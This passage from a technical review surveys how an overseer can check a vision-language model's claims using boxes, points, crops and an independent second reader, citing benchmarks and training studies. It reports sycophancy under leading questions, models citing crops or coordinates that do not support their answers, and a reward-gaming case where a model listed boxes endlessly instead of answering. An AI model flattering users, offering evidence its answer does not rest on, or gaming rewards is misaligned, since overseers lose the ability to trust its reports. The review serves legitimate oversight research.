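When two boxes overlap, one object may be hiding part of the other, but the coordinates don't show which object is behind. Box size doesn't show this either, because a small object nearby and a large one far away can have boxes of the same size.

True distance is even harder to establish from boxes. The gap between the kettle and the toaster is 240 pixels, and converting that to centimetres requires a scale. If the overseer assumes that the kettle, which is 480 pixels wide, is 20 centimetres wide, the gap is about 10 centimetres. This only works if both appliances are equally far from the camera. If the toaster were half a metre further back, the boxes could be identical, but the real gap would be at least half a metre.

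A depth model can supply the missing dimension by estimating how far the surface at each pixel is from the camera. A program can take the median depth inside each object's mask, since a box would include background, and pass the two medians to the overseer to compare as it would x coordinates. The overseer must still trust the depth model, much as it trusts a second reader, and should treat a small difference between the two estimates as weak evidence.

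"Left" is also ambiguous because it depends on the frame of reference. All the tests so far use the camera's frame, in which left means towards x = 0. In an object's frame, left is the object's own left-hand side. Suppose a person at x = 500 faces the camera and a cup is at x = 650. The cup is to the right of the person in the picture, but it is on the person's left. If the person turned around, the two frames would agree. If the person stood in profile, their left would point towards or away from the camera, and the x coordinates would be little evidence of whether the cup was on their left.

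This problem mainly affects things with an obvious front, such as people, vehicles and chairs, rather than jars. It also affects whoever acts on the description. A robot on the far side of the counter that goes to its own left of the toaster will end up on the wrong side. The simplest remedy is to name the frame in the claim, as in "left in the picture". If the claim uses the object's frame, the overseer can ask a second reader which way the object in the crop is facing, and reverse the result of the x test if it faces the camera.

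### GenEval and its successors

In a related field, researchers have long compared boxes to test whether a text-to-image model has drawn what a prompt asked for. *GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) used an object detector, Mask2Former, to find the objects in a generated image and a short program to compare their boxes. Its 553 prompts included 100 about position, each placing one object left of, right of, above or below another.

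Ghosh and colleagues compared centres rather than edges, with a safety margin. If the centres are at xA and xB and the boxes have widths wA and wB, then B counts as being to the right of A only if

xB > xA + c(wA + wB), with c = 0.1.

For the kettle and the toaster, the margin is 0.1 × (120 + 180) = 30 units, and the centres are 210 apart, so the toaster passes easily. The margin exists because image models often drew two objects merged or on top of each other, and people did not see such objects as side by side. The vertical rule works the same way with heights, but the version printed for "above" has a greater-than sign that must be a misprint for less-than. As printed, it would count the toaster as above the kettle, even though the toaster's centre is slightly lower.

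On position prompts, GenEval's method agreed with human annotators 82.3 percent of the time, while the annotators agreed with one another 79.7 percent of the time. But the three sources of images in the study succeeded on only 3 to 13 percent of these prompts by GenEval's own scoring. Most of the agreement must therefore have been about images that were wrong, perhaps often because an object was missing. The study gives less information about how well the rule recognizes a correct relation.

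This began to matter as image models improved. In *GenEval 2*, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) collected over 23,000 human judgements of images from eight models. For two older models, Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SDXL, GenEval's overall scores were within about 3 percentage points of the human scores. For Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, GenEval's score was 75.4 percent and the human score was 93.1, a difference of 17.7 points. The images had changed, but GenEval still used the same detector, Mask2Former. It had been trained on ordinary photographs, in which dining tables mostly appear from above with chairs or people around them, and in one newer image it apparently mistook a dining table for a bench.

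The geometric rule also caused errors. Kamath and colleagues give the example of a suitcase under a table. Suppose the table's box, which includes its legs, is [200,300,800,800] and the suitcase's is [400,480,600,760]. The suitcase's centre is only 70 units below the table's, less than the required margin of 0.1 × (500 + 280) = 78, so GenEval would not count the suitcase as below the table. Here "under" means beneath the tabletop, but the table's box doesn't mark the tabletop's lower edge.

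An audit in *EPIC* (2026), which presents a method for steering image generation, supports the same conclusion. GPT-5.5 reviewed 227 images that GenEval had failed and judged 190 of them correct, including some about position. The audit relies on one model's judgment. It also covers only the failures, so it does not show how many images GenEval wrongly passed.

The replacement, GenEval 2, adds the relations "in front of" and "behind" and drops box arithmetic. A vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, answers a separate question about each part of the prompt, and a scoring method called Soft-TIFA combines the answers. Soft-TIFA's AUROC against human judgement, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen correct image above an incorrect one, was 94.5 percent, compared with 92.4 percent for a method that uses one question about the whole prompt. The 94.5 percent covers counts and attributes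 as well as relations, so it doesn't measure how well the model judges depth.

*DynEval* (2026) moves further away from coordinates. It criticizes GenEval's dependence on a detector and trains a model to score the image directly. Both changes suit researchers who have the image, but an overseer without it gets a verdict it has to take on trust instead of two boxes it could compare.

*GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) brought the coordinates back and added a check on them. For a difficult question, a vision-language model draws boxes or lines on the image, then checks the marked image to see whether each mark is in the right place. If not, it tries again. Once the marks pass, a fixed script does the arithmetic. One prompt describes a compass whose needle points towards the setting sun. The pipeline extends a line along the needle, outlines the sun and tests whether the two meet. Unlike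 a box, the line records a direction, but only within the flat picture.

Hu and colleagues compared this with asking the model directly on 117 hard questions, not all of them spatial. Direct answers matched the human answer 68.4 percent of the time, compared with 91.5 percent for answers based on checked marks. The marking method used an average of 59.5 model queries per image. When the marks still failed after the last attempt, often because objects were tiny or covered one another, they withheld the score. An overseer could likewise leave a relation undecided when the second reader can't confirm both boxes.

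## Crops as evidence for attributes and written text

Two boxes can show whether the kettle is left of the toaster, but not what either object looks like. If someone painted the kettle blue and photographed it again from the same spot, an accurate model would output the same box, [540,300,660,560]. Boxes also don't show an object's material, its condition (such as a chipped rim) or any text on it. The jar's box would be the same if its label read SUGAR instead of FLOUR. Someone has to look at a crop to check these claims, because only the pixels contain the evidence.

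### From the box to an answer

Suppose the model outputs the claim that the jar's label reads FLOUR and gives the label's box as [390,470,440,510]. The overseer first checks that the box is valid and small enough to single something out, and this one covers 0.2 percent of the picture. A program that has the original 4000 by 3000 pixel photograph then converts the box to a region 200 pixels wide and 120 high. It adds a margin, say a quarter of the region's width and height on each side, and cuts out a crop of 300 by 180 pixels.

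The second reader receives the crop and a neutral question, "What does the label say?" It sees neither the claim nor the rest of the description, and it may answer that the text is unreadable. The overseer compares the answer with the claim and records the claim as supported, contradicted or undecided.

For text, the comparison needs a rule about small differences. A common measure counts the single-character edits that turn one string into the other, divides by the length of the longer string, and subtracts the result from 1. If the reader answers FLOOR, one letter in five is wrong and the similarity is 0.8. *ZoomGain* (Shen, He and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of small details in large photographs, gives no credit for a transcription with a similarity below 0.7, so FLOOR would still earn 0.8. That is reasonable for a benchmark but dangerous for a best-before date, since 12/03/2027 and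 12/08/2027 have a similarity of 0.9. An overseer should demand an exact match for dates, prices and serial numbers.

Answers about attributes can also be correct but too vague. If the claim is that the kettle is steel and the reader answers "metal", the answer is consistent with the claim but doesn't confirm it, because an aluminium kettle is also metal.

### Why the question should not contain the answer

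If a reader tends to say yes, its yes to a leading question is weak evidence. Suppose it answers yes to "Does the label say FLOUR?" 95 percent of the time when the label does and 50 percent of the time when it doesn't. If the overseer initially thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the label says FLOUR, a yes raises that probability to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.50), or about 66 percent. Now suppose the same reader, asked neutrally what the label says, answers FLOUR 90 percent of the time when that is the word and 1 percent of the time when it isn't. An answer of FLOUR then raises the probability from 50 percent to about 99 percent.

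Colours give weaker support than words because there are fewer of them to choose from. If the reader wrongly called one in ten kettles of other colours red, an unprompted "red" would raise the probability that the kettle is red to only 90 percent.

Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. *PENDULUM* (2025), a benchmark for sycophancy in vision-language models, describes earlier work in which leading questions substantially lowered accuracy on standard tests. Softer wording doesn't reliably prevent this. In tests of video models, *Flattery in Motion* (2025) found that polite hints sometimes swayed answers more than forceful ones did, as with GPT-4o mini. The models were least sycophantic on questions about where something was, probably because the answer was plainly visible, so a sharp crop may also reduce sycophancy somewhat.

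Even when a question is neutral, the object itself can hint at an answer. A reader that expects a white kitchen jar to hold flour may read blurred letters as FLOUR. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) tested whether instructions could stop models from answering from prior knowledge. Telling them to rely only on what was visible raised accuracy by 1.87 points, and asking them to double-check raised it by 2.70. Readable letters are likely to help more than either instruction.

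### How a crop preserves detail

Many vision-language models shrink a large photograph before they process it. Suppose the jar's label also has a date in digits 12 pixels high. If a model reduces the photograph from 4,000 pixels wide to 1,000, the digits become 3 pixels high. An 8 needs at least five rows of pixels to be legible, because it has three horizontal strokes with two gaps between them. With only three rows, it can't be reliably distinguished from a 3 or a 6.

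A 300 by 180 crop from the original fits within the same limit without shrinking, so the digits keep their full height of 12 pixels. The program can enlarge the crop if the reader handles bigger letters better, but enlargement adds no detail. Cropping from the reduced copy doesn't help, because the digits there are already only 3 pixels high.

Shen and colleagues built ZoomGain from this difference between the two views. A model described the same region twice, once from the full image with a red box around the region and once from the crop. Another model wrote questions about details that appeared only in the description of the crop, such as the colour of a distant runner's shoes. Two models answered each question ten times from the crop, and the researchers kept a question only if both were right at least six times. They also discarded questions that three models could all answer fairly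 often without the image. Human reviewers chose 1,000 of the remaining questions, of which 472 were about attributes, 434 about text and 94 about counts.

Shen and colleagues then gave 28 models the full images. The best, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 61.08 percent, and only five models exceeded 50. Qwen3-VL 235B, one of the two models that had checked the answers from the crops, scored 40.51 percent on the full images. Models were also less accurate on questions about smaller objects. Their average accuracy was 55.2 percent for the largest quarter of objects and 28.9 percent for the smallest quarter, which covered less than 0.4 percent of the image and would include the jar's label.

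These scores don't show how often a crop would help with an ordinary claim, because the pipeline kept only details that crops had made clearer. The wrong answers are more useful to an overseer. On the multiple-choice attribute questions, 71.7 percent of wrong choices were mistakes that models had already made from the full image while the researchers were building the benchmark, compared with the 54.5 percent expected from random choice among the wrong options. Models from different developers tended to make the same plausible guess, such as naming a hockey equipment brand for an unreadable logo on a hockey player's trousers. Two models that agree after looking at the same full image may therefore share a mistake. A model that sees only the crop is a better check, even if it is weaker.

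At least 13.4 percent of the transcriptions that lost marks were copies of other text in the scene. A crop removes most of that other text.

### Whether the crop itself causes the gain

A crop might improve accuracy only because the model gets a second look, not because of what the crop shows. *What do MLLMs know about 'Waldo'?* (2026), a study of scenes with many similar objects, separated these explanations by having models choose a region and then answer from it. When the chosen region had an IoU of at most 25 percent with the right one, accuracy was 38.6 percent, about the same as the 39.0 percent from the full image. When the IoU was at least 75 percent, accuracy rose to 48.6 percent. A second pass over the unchanged image did not account for the gain. Part of the difference may still come from easier questions, since a model that can find an object can probably also describe it.

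A crop can also be relevant without containing the answer. For the date on the jar, a crop of the lid would be related to the question but would not help answer it. *Learning to Look Again* (2026) compared ways of training a model to choose crops. One version learned from how much each crop improved the prediction of the right answer, and another from how closely the crop's content matched the question. The first version scored 4.69 points higher on average across four benchmarks.

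The size of the gain also depends on the model. The benchmark in *Zooming without Zooming* (2026) compares models' answers to the same question from a full image and from a crop of the evidence. Training on answers derived from crops narrowed the gap to 15.26 percent for an 8-billion-parameter model, the smallest gap of the models tested. That model still answered better from the crop, but it did almost as well from the full image as Qwen3-VL 8B did from the crop without this training.

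### When the crop misleads the reader

A crop can cut off part of a word or phrase. If a jar's label reads SUGAR FREE and the crop ends after the first word, the reader will correctly report SUGAR and confirm a false claim. The overseer can ask whether any writing touches the edge of the crop and, if it does, have the program widen the crop and ask again. In a similar audit by Shen and colleagues, a model compared the crop with the full photograph and checked whether text or objects continued past the edge. The model could keep a question, narrow it to a complete block of text, or drop it.

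Judging some attributes requires seeing things outside the crop. A jar that fills the frame looks the same whether it is large or small, so "the large jar" needs other jars for comparison. "The mugs match" needs both mugs in one picture, because a reader who sees them separately may answer "red" twice for two different reds. Apparent colour also depends on the light. A white mug under an amber lamp can look orange in a tight crop, whereas a wider view might show that the white wall behind it looks orange too. In these cases, the crop may be what causes the reader and the model to disagree.

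A wide margin solves some of these problems, and Wang, Kang and colleagues (2025) enlarged the boxes in *VGR*'s training data to preserve context. But readers differ in how much context they can use. In tests on screenshots, *Zoom in, Click out* (2025) found that the general-purpose Qwen3-VL 32B became more accurate as the minimum crop size grew, while UI-Venus 7B, a model specialized in interfaces, did best with tight crops and lost accuracy as they included more background. An overseer that relies on one reader should test that reader on crops with known answers to find which margin suits it.

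A box that is too big doesn't single out the object. If it covers the whole counter, a reader can confirm that it contains the word FLOUR without showing that the word is on the jar. The crop also loses its resolution advantage, because the model has to shrink it again. The overseer can catch oversized boxes from their coordinates alone by setting a maximum area for each kind of object.

A good crop of the wrong object is the hardest failure to notice. Suppose the claim is "the mug nearest the kettle is chipped", but the box surrounds a chipped mug at the far end of the counter. The reader will report a mug with a chip, which matches the claim. Asking "What is this object, and what condition is it in?" would reveal if the box surrounded a chipped bowl instead, but not that it surrounds the wrong mug. To check that, the overseer can compare the mug's coordinates with the kettle's, or show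 the reader a wider view with the box drawn on it and ask which mug it surrounds. The wider view should come after the close one, in a separate question, so that the reader can't use it to guess the detail.

When a crop contains several objects of the same kind, Shen and colleagues draw a red rectangle around the one in question. This distinguishes between two mugs in one crop, but the marked mug may still not be the one the claim refers to.

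### Models that zoom in on the wrong place

Some recent models crop the image while they work out an answer. The answer may not depend on these crops, even though they look like ready-made evidence. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Accuracy* with 200 questions about high-resolution images. Half asked about something visible, and half also required reasoning or background knowledge. Annotators drew a box around the smallest piece of evidence each question needed. On average, the evidence covered 0.32 percent of the image for the first half and 0.63 percent for the second.

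DeepEyes, a model that cropped the image for every question, answered 79 percent of the questions about visible details correctly, 41 percent with a crop that matched the evidence and 38 percent with a crop that didn't. On the reasoning questions, it answered 27 percent correctly with a matching crop and 33 percent correctly with a crop that missed the evidence, so more than half of its correct answers there came with a crop that didn't support them. Qwen3-VL 32B did much better on visible details, where 71 percent of its answers were right and matched the evidence and 9 percent were right but didn't match it.

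Li and colleagues also single out Thyme, for which the share of right answers with unmatched crops reached 57 percent on reasoning questions. That figure deserves less weight because Thyme cropped the image for only 7 percent of those 100 questions. Its percentages are consistent with a total of seven cases, four of them right answers with an unmatched crop.

Their overlap measure is also lenient. It divides the area shared by the crop and the evidence by the area of whichever is smaller, and counts any result above 0.5 as a match. A crop of the entire photograph would score 1 because it contains all of the jar's label, although its IoU with the label is 0.002. A sliver showing only the letter L would also score 1, because all of it lies inside the label. The share of crops that a second reader could use may therefore be lower than the reported scores suggest.

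A well-placed crop doesn't guarantee a right answer. Mini-o3, another model that zooms, matched the evidence on 78 percent of the reasoning questions, but in 28 percent of all cases it matched the evidence and still answered wrongly. Some, but not all, of these errors are failures of reasoning. In one published example, the model Pixel Reasoner cropped a child almost perfectly but reported that the child was sitting when the child was standing.

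A model can answer correctly despite a bad crop partly because it still has the full image. *Learning to Focus and Precise Cropping* (2026) replaced the crops with random noise and concluded that a model tends to answer from the full image when that image is detailed enough. Earlier training methods had taken the crop from an image of the same resolution as the one the model already had, so the crop added no new information. Even when the researchers shrank the full image and cut the crop from the sharp original, the model did not use the crop well.

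An overseer's second reader who sees only the crop can't answer from elsewhere in the image. If the crop shows an empty patch of wall, the overseer records the claim as unsupported, even if it is true. This is a reason to withhold the full image when first asking about a detail.

### Diagrams that need several crops

One crop is often not enough to support a claim about a diagram. In a bar chart of drink sales, the bars show that the green one is tallest, the legend shows that green stands for tea, and the axis shows the amount. To check the claim "tea sold best, at 400 cups", the overseer needs all three regions.

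Iyengar, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *DRAGON*, measured how well models find such sets of regions. They collected questions about charts, maps, circuits, infographics and science diagrams from six existing datasets, and people verified the evidence boxes for 2,445 test questions. They gave eight models the diagram, the question and the correct answer, and asked each model to mark everything a person would need to verify the answer.

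The models often found one relevant region but seldom all of them. On one of the two map datasets, Claude Opus 4.6 had an average IoU of 53.7 percent for its best-matching box, but its F1 over all boxes was 21.8 percent. The best F1 of any model was 5.7 percent on circuits and 4.0 percent on infographics. On the same maps, asking Claude to re-examine the diagram instead of asking directly raised its best-box IoU from 51.1 to 58.4 percent, but F1 barely changed, from 22.9 to 22.3 percent.

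These scores are low partly because the format is difficult. A box fits a thin wire or a curved arrow badly, and different sets of regions can justify the same answer. On a sample of circuit questions, annotators agreed 73 percent of the time on whether a set of regions covered the full chain of reasoning. Iyengar and colleagues conclude that models often answer correctly without finding the evidence, but since every model received the answer, the experiment shows only that they often fail to find the evidence. That is enough reason for an overseer to ask what each region contributes and to treat a missing legend or axis as a gap in the evidence.

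### Page regions in documents

Systems that answer questions about long documents use crops as citations. *CiteVQA* (2026) requires models to cite a page number and a box for each piece of evidence, and forbids a box around an entire page. In *Look as You Think* (2025), the model gives a box and a page image for the final answer and for each element it uses in its reasoning, so a reader can find the step that went wrong. *DocAttriBench* (2026) requires the whole paragraph when the evidence is part of one, which makes the crop less likely to leave out a "not".

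*VisProve* (2026) also labels each region by how it supports the answer. "Quotation" means the answer repeats the page with at most minor rewording, "compression" means it condenses what the page states, and "inference" means it needs a comparison, a calculation or other reasoning. An overseer can use the labels to see how much work remains after the reader has transcribed the region. Checking a quotation requires comparing two strings, while checking an inference, such as a change in revenue between two years, also requires redoing the subtraction.

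For documents, the model doesn't even need to give coordinates. In *Evidence Attribution in Visual Document Understanding without Coordinates or Region Labels* (2026), the model quotes the supporting words and software finds them on the page. A text-only overseer with a trusted transcript can search it for the quotation and reject the quotation if it doesn't appear. The search is less useful when a phrase occurs on several pages, and it doesn't work for a photograph or an unlabelled curve.

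### Testing the second reader

All of these checks depend on the second reader using the pixels it receives. One way to test this is to change the image and see whether the answer changes. If someone edits a label from FLOUR to SUGAR and the reader still reports FLOUR, it may be ignoring the image.

Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge*, show why that conclusion can be wrong. They studied models that judge whether a written explanation fits an image, which is close to a second reader's job. Suppose the explanation says the kettle is blue when it is red. The test keeps the explanation and edits the image to make the kettle blue, so a good judge should now approve. If the verdict stays the same, either the judge did not use the image or it used the image but failed to detect the edit. Khanbayov and Kurban call this ambiguity the perceptibility confound.

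They distinguish the two possibilities with another test on the unedited image. The judge scores a correct explanation ("the kettle is red") and a false one ("the kettle is blue"), and the detection rate is the share of cases in which it scores the correct one higher. If the two explanations are equally plausible as text, a judge that can't see the image should do this at most half the time, so a clearly higher rate shows that the judge uses the image.

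The two results can also be combined into an estimate of how often the judge can read the original attribute but misses the edit:

missed edits = detection rate − edit score − false changes.

The edit score is the share of verdicts that change after a meaningful edit, minus the share that change when the researchers only re-encode the picture (false changes). Averaged over four datasets, Gemini 3.5 Flash had a detection rate of 0.87 and an edit score of 0.70. False changes account for about 0.03 of the difference, which leaves about 0.14 for missed edits. The formula assumes that a judge that misreads the original doesn't read it as the false value. This is a poor assumption when an attribute has only two possible values, as in two of the datasets.

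Khanbayov and Kurban tested nine judges on the four datasets, or 36 combinations. In six, the edit score was below 0.20 but the detection rate was above one half, so an auditor who relied on the edit score would have wrongly concluded that the judge ignored the image. In the most extreme case, Llama 3.2 Vision detected every false explanation and had an edit score of zero. But that case has only 22 examples, and a follow-up found that the cut-off between approving and rejecting had hidden some changes in the judges' scores on that dataset. The threshold of one half also needs care, because detection rates reached as high as 0.64 when the researchers withheld the images, although none differed reliably from one half.

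The distinction affects what an overseer should do about a failed test. If the reader can't tell FLOUR from SUGAR in the edited crop but can tell true statements from false ones on untouched crops, a sharper or larger crop may solve the problem. If it fails both tests, the letters may still be too small, so the overseer should repeat the tests with large, clear labels before replacing the reader. In either case, the reader's answers about crops of that quality should not count as confirmation.

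Blanking the image is a poor substitute for these tests. The four proprietary judges changed their verdicts in 77 percent of cases when Khanbayov and Kurban blanked the image, but in only 57 percent when they swapped in an unrelated one. A reader can evidently detect that a picture is missing without making close use of the one it is given. Results also varied more between tasks than between judges, so a reader that proved reliable on printed labels still needs a separate test on colours or chipped rims.

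## Comparisons of points and boxes, and whether models use them

The argument for using points for counts and paired boxes for relations is based on what an overseer can check. It doesn't show whether a model also answers better when it uses the matching format. Two studies from 2026 tested this by training models, and their results partly conflict.

Zhang and colleagues trained Gemma3-4B, a small open model from Google, on about 20,000 reasoning traces, which are written-out steps from a question to its answer. They made two versions of each trace with the same words, one marking objects with boxes and the other with points. The model first learned to imitate the traces, which is called supervised fine-tuning. It then wrote its own answers, and reinforcement learning made the high-scoring ones more likely.

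Points beat boxes on counting, but only by 39.3 percent to 38.8 on TallyBench. On spatial tasks, boxes led by 68.1 to 64.7 on VSR, which asks whether a statement about position is true, but points led by 60.9 to 59.9 on EmbSpatial.

Yan and colleagues made the same comparison with Qwen3-VL 8B and 6,368 traces, after fine-tuning alone, and found nearly the reverse. Boxes did better on CountQA, another counting benchmark, and points did better on two spatial benchmarks.

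The table gives accuracy with boxes minus accuracy with points, in percentage points, so a positive number means accuracy was higher with boxes. The Gemma results have two columns because Zhang and colleagues ran reinforcement learning both with and without an extra reward for accurate locations. The ranges for Qwen are 95 percent confidence intervals.

| Benchmark | Gemma3-4B, no location reward | Gemma3-4B, location reward | Qwen3-VL 8B |
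|---|---|---|---|
| TallyBench (counting) | −1.8 | −0.5 | not tested |
| CountQA (counting) | −1.6 | −0.5 | +2.3 ± 1.7 |
| FSC-147 (counting) | not tested | not tested | +1.2 ± 2.0 |
| VSR (spatial) | +1.4 | +3.4 | −0.4 ± 2.1 |
| EmbSpatial (spatial) | −2.6 | −1.0 | −0.4 ± 1.2 |
| SpatialMQA (spatial) | −1.5 | −0.3 | −1.9 ± 1.5 |
| MultihopSpatial (spatial) | −2.1 | +0.7 | −1.4 ± 1.2 |

The spatial results conflict less than they appear to. Without the location reward, Gemma also did better with points on SpatialMQA and MultihopSpatial, by margins close to Qwen's. Adding the reward raised accuracy with boxes on all six benchmarks but had no clear effect with points. Zhang and colleagues suggest the reward for points was too coarse. A box earns more as its fit improves, whereas a point earns the same anywhere inside the object. Yan and colleagues compared the formats before any such reward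 could affect the results.

The disagreement about counting is harder to explain, but the training data may account for it. About 41 percent of the questions Zhang and colleagues started from were counting questions. Yan and colleagues' traces came only from SpatialMQA and MultihopSpatial, so their CountQA result measures how well training on positions carries over to counting. The starting models also differed. After training with coordinates, Gemma answered 11 to 12 percent of CountQA correctly and Qwen answered 33 to 35 percent. Qwen may have had more practice with boxes before either group's training, though neither study tests this.

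Some of the gaps may also be noise. Yan and colleagues trained three copies of each version, and their intervals account for both the variation between copies and the limited number of questions. Zhang and colleagues averaged four passes over the questions but report no error bars. With the location reward, Gemma's gap on CountQA is about seven of the benchmark's 1,528 questions. If Gemma's results varied as much as Qwen's did, only the VSR gap in that column would clearly exceed the noise.

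Neither points nor boxes consistently score higher, and no gap is larger than 3.4 points. An overseer can therefore ask for whichever format lets it check the claim, points for a count and boxes for a relation, without expecting the choice to make the answers much better or worse.

### Coordinates compared with plain text

The experiment by Zhang and colleagues can't show that coordinates help a model reason about positions, because the text-only version used for comparison deteriorated during reinforcement learning, as its responses grew steadily shorter. On MultihopSpatial, that version scored 4.8 percent, while the original Gemma scored 22.7 percent before any of this training. The versions trained on the same traces, but with coordinates and the location reward, scored 37 to 38 percent. The coordinates may have kept the training stable, as Zhang and colleagues suspect.

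The text-only version Yan and colleagues trained did not collapse this way. After fine-tuning, coordinates improved accuracy by 3.6 ± 2.4 points on CountQA and 2.6 ± 1.3 on FSC-147, but made no clear difference on any of nine spatial and perception benchmarks. After reinforcement learning, the counting gains remained, but the models with coordinates did worse than the text-only models on three spatial benchmarks, by as much as 5.5 ± 1.3 points on VSR.

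An overseer that asks for boxes may therefore get a somewhat less accurate answer. That can be worthwhile, since the overseer can't check a text-only answer at all. Asking for the answer first and the boxes afterwards might avoid the loss of accuracy, but neither study tried this order.

### Randomizing coordinates while the model writes

A model may generate coordinates without using them. Yan and colleagues tested this by corrupting the coordinates in a model's reasoning as the model generated them.

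Suppose a model is working out whether the kettle is left of the toaster, and it writes the kettle's box, [540,300,660,560]. A program immediately replaces the box with random numbers, such as [810,90,930,240]. It also clears the KV-cache, which holds the model's computations for the text so far, so that the model has to continue from the random box instead of stored information about the original. The program does the same to the toaster's box and every later coordinate. The researchers then compare the model's accuracy with and without the replacements, averaging 20 attempts at each question. A model that relied on comparing the two random boxes would get left and right wrong about half the time.

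The timing matters because, if the program waited until the reasoning was complete, the text might already contain the sentence "so the kettle is left of the toaster". The model could then answer from that sentence even if the coordinates above it were wrong.

The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points. V\* is a benchmark about small details in large photographs. Yan and colleagues trained the models in the last two rows.

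| Model | MultihopSpatial | SpatialMQA | V\* | CountQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TreeVGR, fine-tuned only | −0.62 ± 0.33 | −0.50 ± 0.28 | +0.55 ± 0.71 | −0.18 ± 0.26 |
| TreeVGR, fully trained | −0.17 ± 0.22 | −0.21 ± 0.19 | −0.08 ± 0.35 | −3.19 ± 0.22 |
| iVGR | −0.93 ± 0.29 | −0.41 ± 0.32 | −0.99 ± 0.51 | −2.64 ± 0.29 |
| DeepEyes | +0.63 ± 0.24 | +0.02 ± 0.26 | −0.68 ± 0.38 | −0.50 ± 0.24 |
| Coordinates added after object names | −1.64 ± 0.31 | −0.61 ± 0.35 | −2.36 ± 0.59 | −0.23 ± 0.29 |
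| Coordinates in phrases such as "Looking at [516, 472]" | −3.63 ± 0.30 | −2.50 ± 0.35 | −4.16 ± 0.62 | −3.88 ± 0.28 |

None of the four existing models lost as much as 1 point on the spatial and perception benchmarks, and two lost about 3 points on counting. Even the model that depended most on its coordinates lost only 4.2 points when all of them were false. Most of its correct answers must have come from something else, presumably the image, which it still received. The counting models of Alghisi and colleagues relied far more on their points, but those models wrote only coordinates before the total.

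The quality of the training data seems to affect how much a model uses its coordinates. Yan and colleagues replaced increasing shares of the coordinates in their own training data with random ones. When the training data was accurate, randomizing the coordinates in the model's output lowered its MultihopSpatial score by 3.63 points. When all the training coordinates were random, the drop was only 0.15 points, so the model had learned to ignore its coordinates. As the data got worse, the model's accuracy fell on CountQA but stayed about the same on spatial and perception questions. TreeVGR's training data contained errors such as the box shared by a fence and a vehicle, which may be why the model uses its boxes so little.

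TreeVGR's stable accuracy with randomized boxes may have another explanation. *Traceable Evidence Enhanced Visual Grounded Reasoning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes inserting a random wrong box into about 4,700 training traces, followed by the words "Wait, this box seems to be wrong". A model trained this way may recognize a randomized box as an error and discard it. If so, its stable accuracy would partly reflect a useful skill, not just indifference to coordinates.

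Another limitation of the test is that it measures average accuracy, which would not change if false coordinates turned some right answers wrong and an equal number of wrong answers right. A related test in *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (2025) measures how much the answers themselves change. It replaces a crop that the model chose with one from a different place that overlaps the original at most slightly.

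A changed answer doesn't prove that the model used the evidence properly. *Visual Evidence Under Cross-Examination* (2026) points out that an observation can influence an answer without helping the option it supports. For example, a false box might distract the model. The study therefore sets a stricter standard, under which valid evidence should help the option it supports, and changing the evidence to support another option should help that option instead.

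### Objects that are hard to describe

Yan and colleagues think coordinates help when a model has to keep track of something it can't easily describe in words. For example, if there are five white mugs on a counter, "the white mug" doesn't identify any one of them, so a model counting them needs another way to remember which ones it has already counted. This would explain why coordinates helped with counting but not with most questions about position, where the objects usually have distinct names.

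They tested the idea with three artificial tasks. In wire-tracing, a picture has eight lettered terminals on each side with curved wires running between them, and the model must find where the wire from a given terminal ends. One version of Qwen3-VL 8B learned to describe its progress along the wire in words, and another learned to give coordinates. The version with coordinates was right 69.3 percent of the time, and the version with words 24.4 percent. Guessing would be right 12.5 percent of the time.

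In the second task, the model had to count the grey polygons that matched an outlined one. It reached 95.2 percent accuracy with coordinates, compared with 34.4 percent for a version that answered without reasoning. In the third task, it followed arrows from blob to blob. Words are a poor substitute for coordinates, as the traces for this task show. The version with coordinates learned to write "the blob at [311, 632]", while the version without them had to write "the blob at the middle left of the image (the sixth from the left)".

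Yan and colleagues then added text labels to the pictures, so that the same blob became "blob 37". With labels, the versions that reasoned in words beat the ones that used coordinates on all three tasks. This reversal is good evidence for their account that coordinates mainly serve as names for things that have none. They trained each version only once, so small differences could be due to chance, but a 45-point gap on wire-tracing is unlikely to be.

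They also built BrickVision, a benchmark of 1,000 questions about piles of toy bricks that differ only in their geometry. Of the general-purpose models they tested, GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 68.7 percent, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 at 26.1 percent. When Yan and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on such scenes, it scored 82.9 percent with coordinates and 61.2 percent with words alone. The difference was greatest when the model had to count bricks that met some condition, such as having a smaller brick on top. It scored 95.3 percent on those questions with coordinates and 66.4 percent with words.

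In cases like these, an overseer probably needs coordinates as much as the model does. A second reader can check each stretch of wire between two listed points, but a description like "the wire continues near the middle of the picture" is hard to check.

### Giving models the correct boxes

Randomization shows what happens when all the locations are wrong, whereas Wang and colleagues gave models the right ones. Their benchmark, TreeBench, has 405 multiple-choice questions about crowded photographs, in which the relevant objects cover about 3 percent of the picture on average. The benchmark includes a box for every object that a question depends on.

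When the researchers added these boxes to the question as text, all six models they tested improved, by 2.5 to 6.9 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 54.1 to 61.0 percent, and OpenAI's o3 from 54.8 to 58.3. Since o3 still got more than 40 percent of the questions wrong, finding the objects can't have been its only difficulty. The boxes may also have helped in ways unrelated to location, because a model given three boxes can infer that three objects matter.

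Wang and colleagues also hid the relevant objects and asked the questions again. The six models then scored between 29 and 34 percent, not far above guessing, which confirms that the boxes mark the right evidence.

A correct location helps with some kinds of claim more than others. When models drew their own boxes, accurate boxes went together with correct answers on questions about what an object looks like, but the connection was weaker on questions that required further reasoning, such as which way something lies from another person's point of view. No model got more than 22.4 percent of those viewpoint questions right. An overseer that has confirmed both boxes for such a claim has checked only where things are in the image, which is the easier part.

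Wang and colleagues also found that rewarding accurate boxes during training raised TreeVGR's score on TreeBench from 38.0 to 50.4 percent, yet in the randomization test the same model barely used its boxes on spatial and perception questions. These results can both be true if learning to draw good boxes makes a model better at seeing small objects, whether or not it later uses the boxes. It is also possible that TreeVGR depends more on its boxes on TreeBench, where Yan and colleagues did not report the randomization test.

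The reward needed careful design. When it checked only that every relevant object had a matching box, the model learned to list boxes endlessly. Its score for covering the objects rose to 78.3 percent, but its accuracy fell to zero because it never gave an answer.

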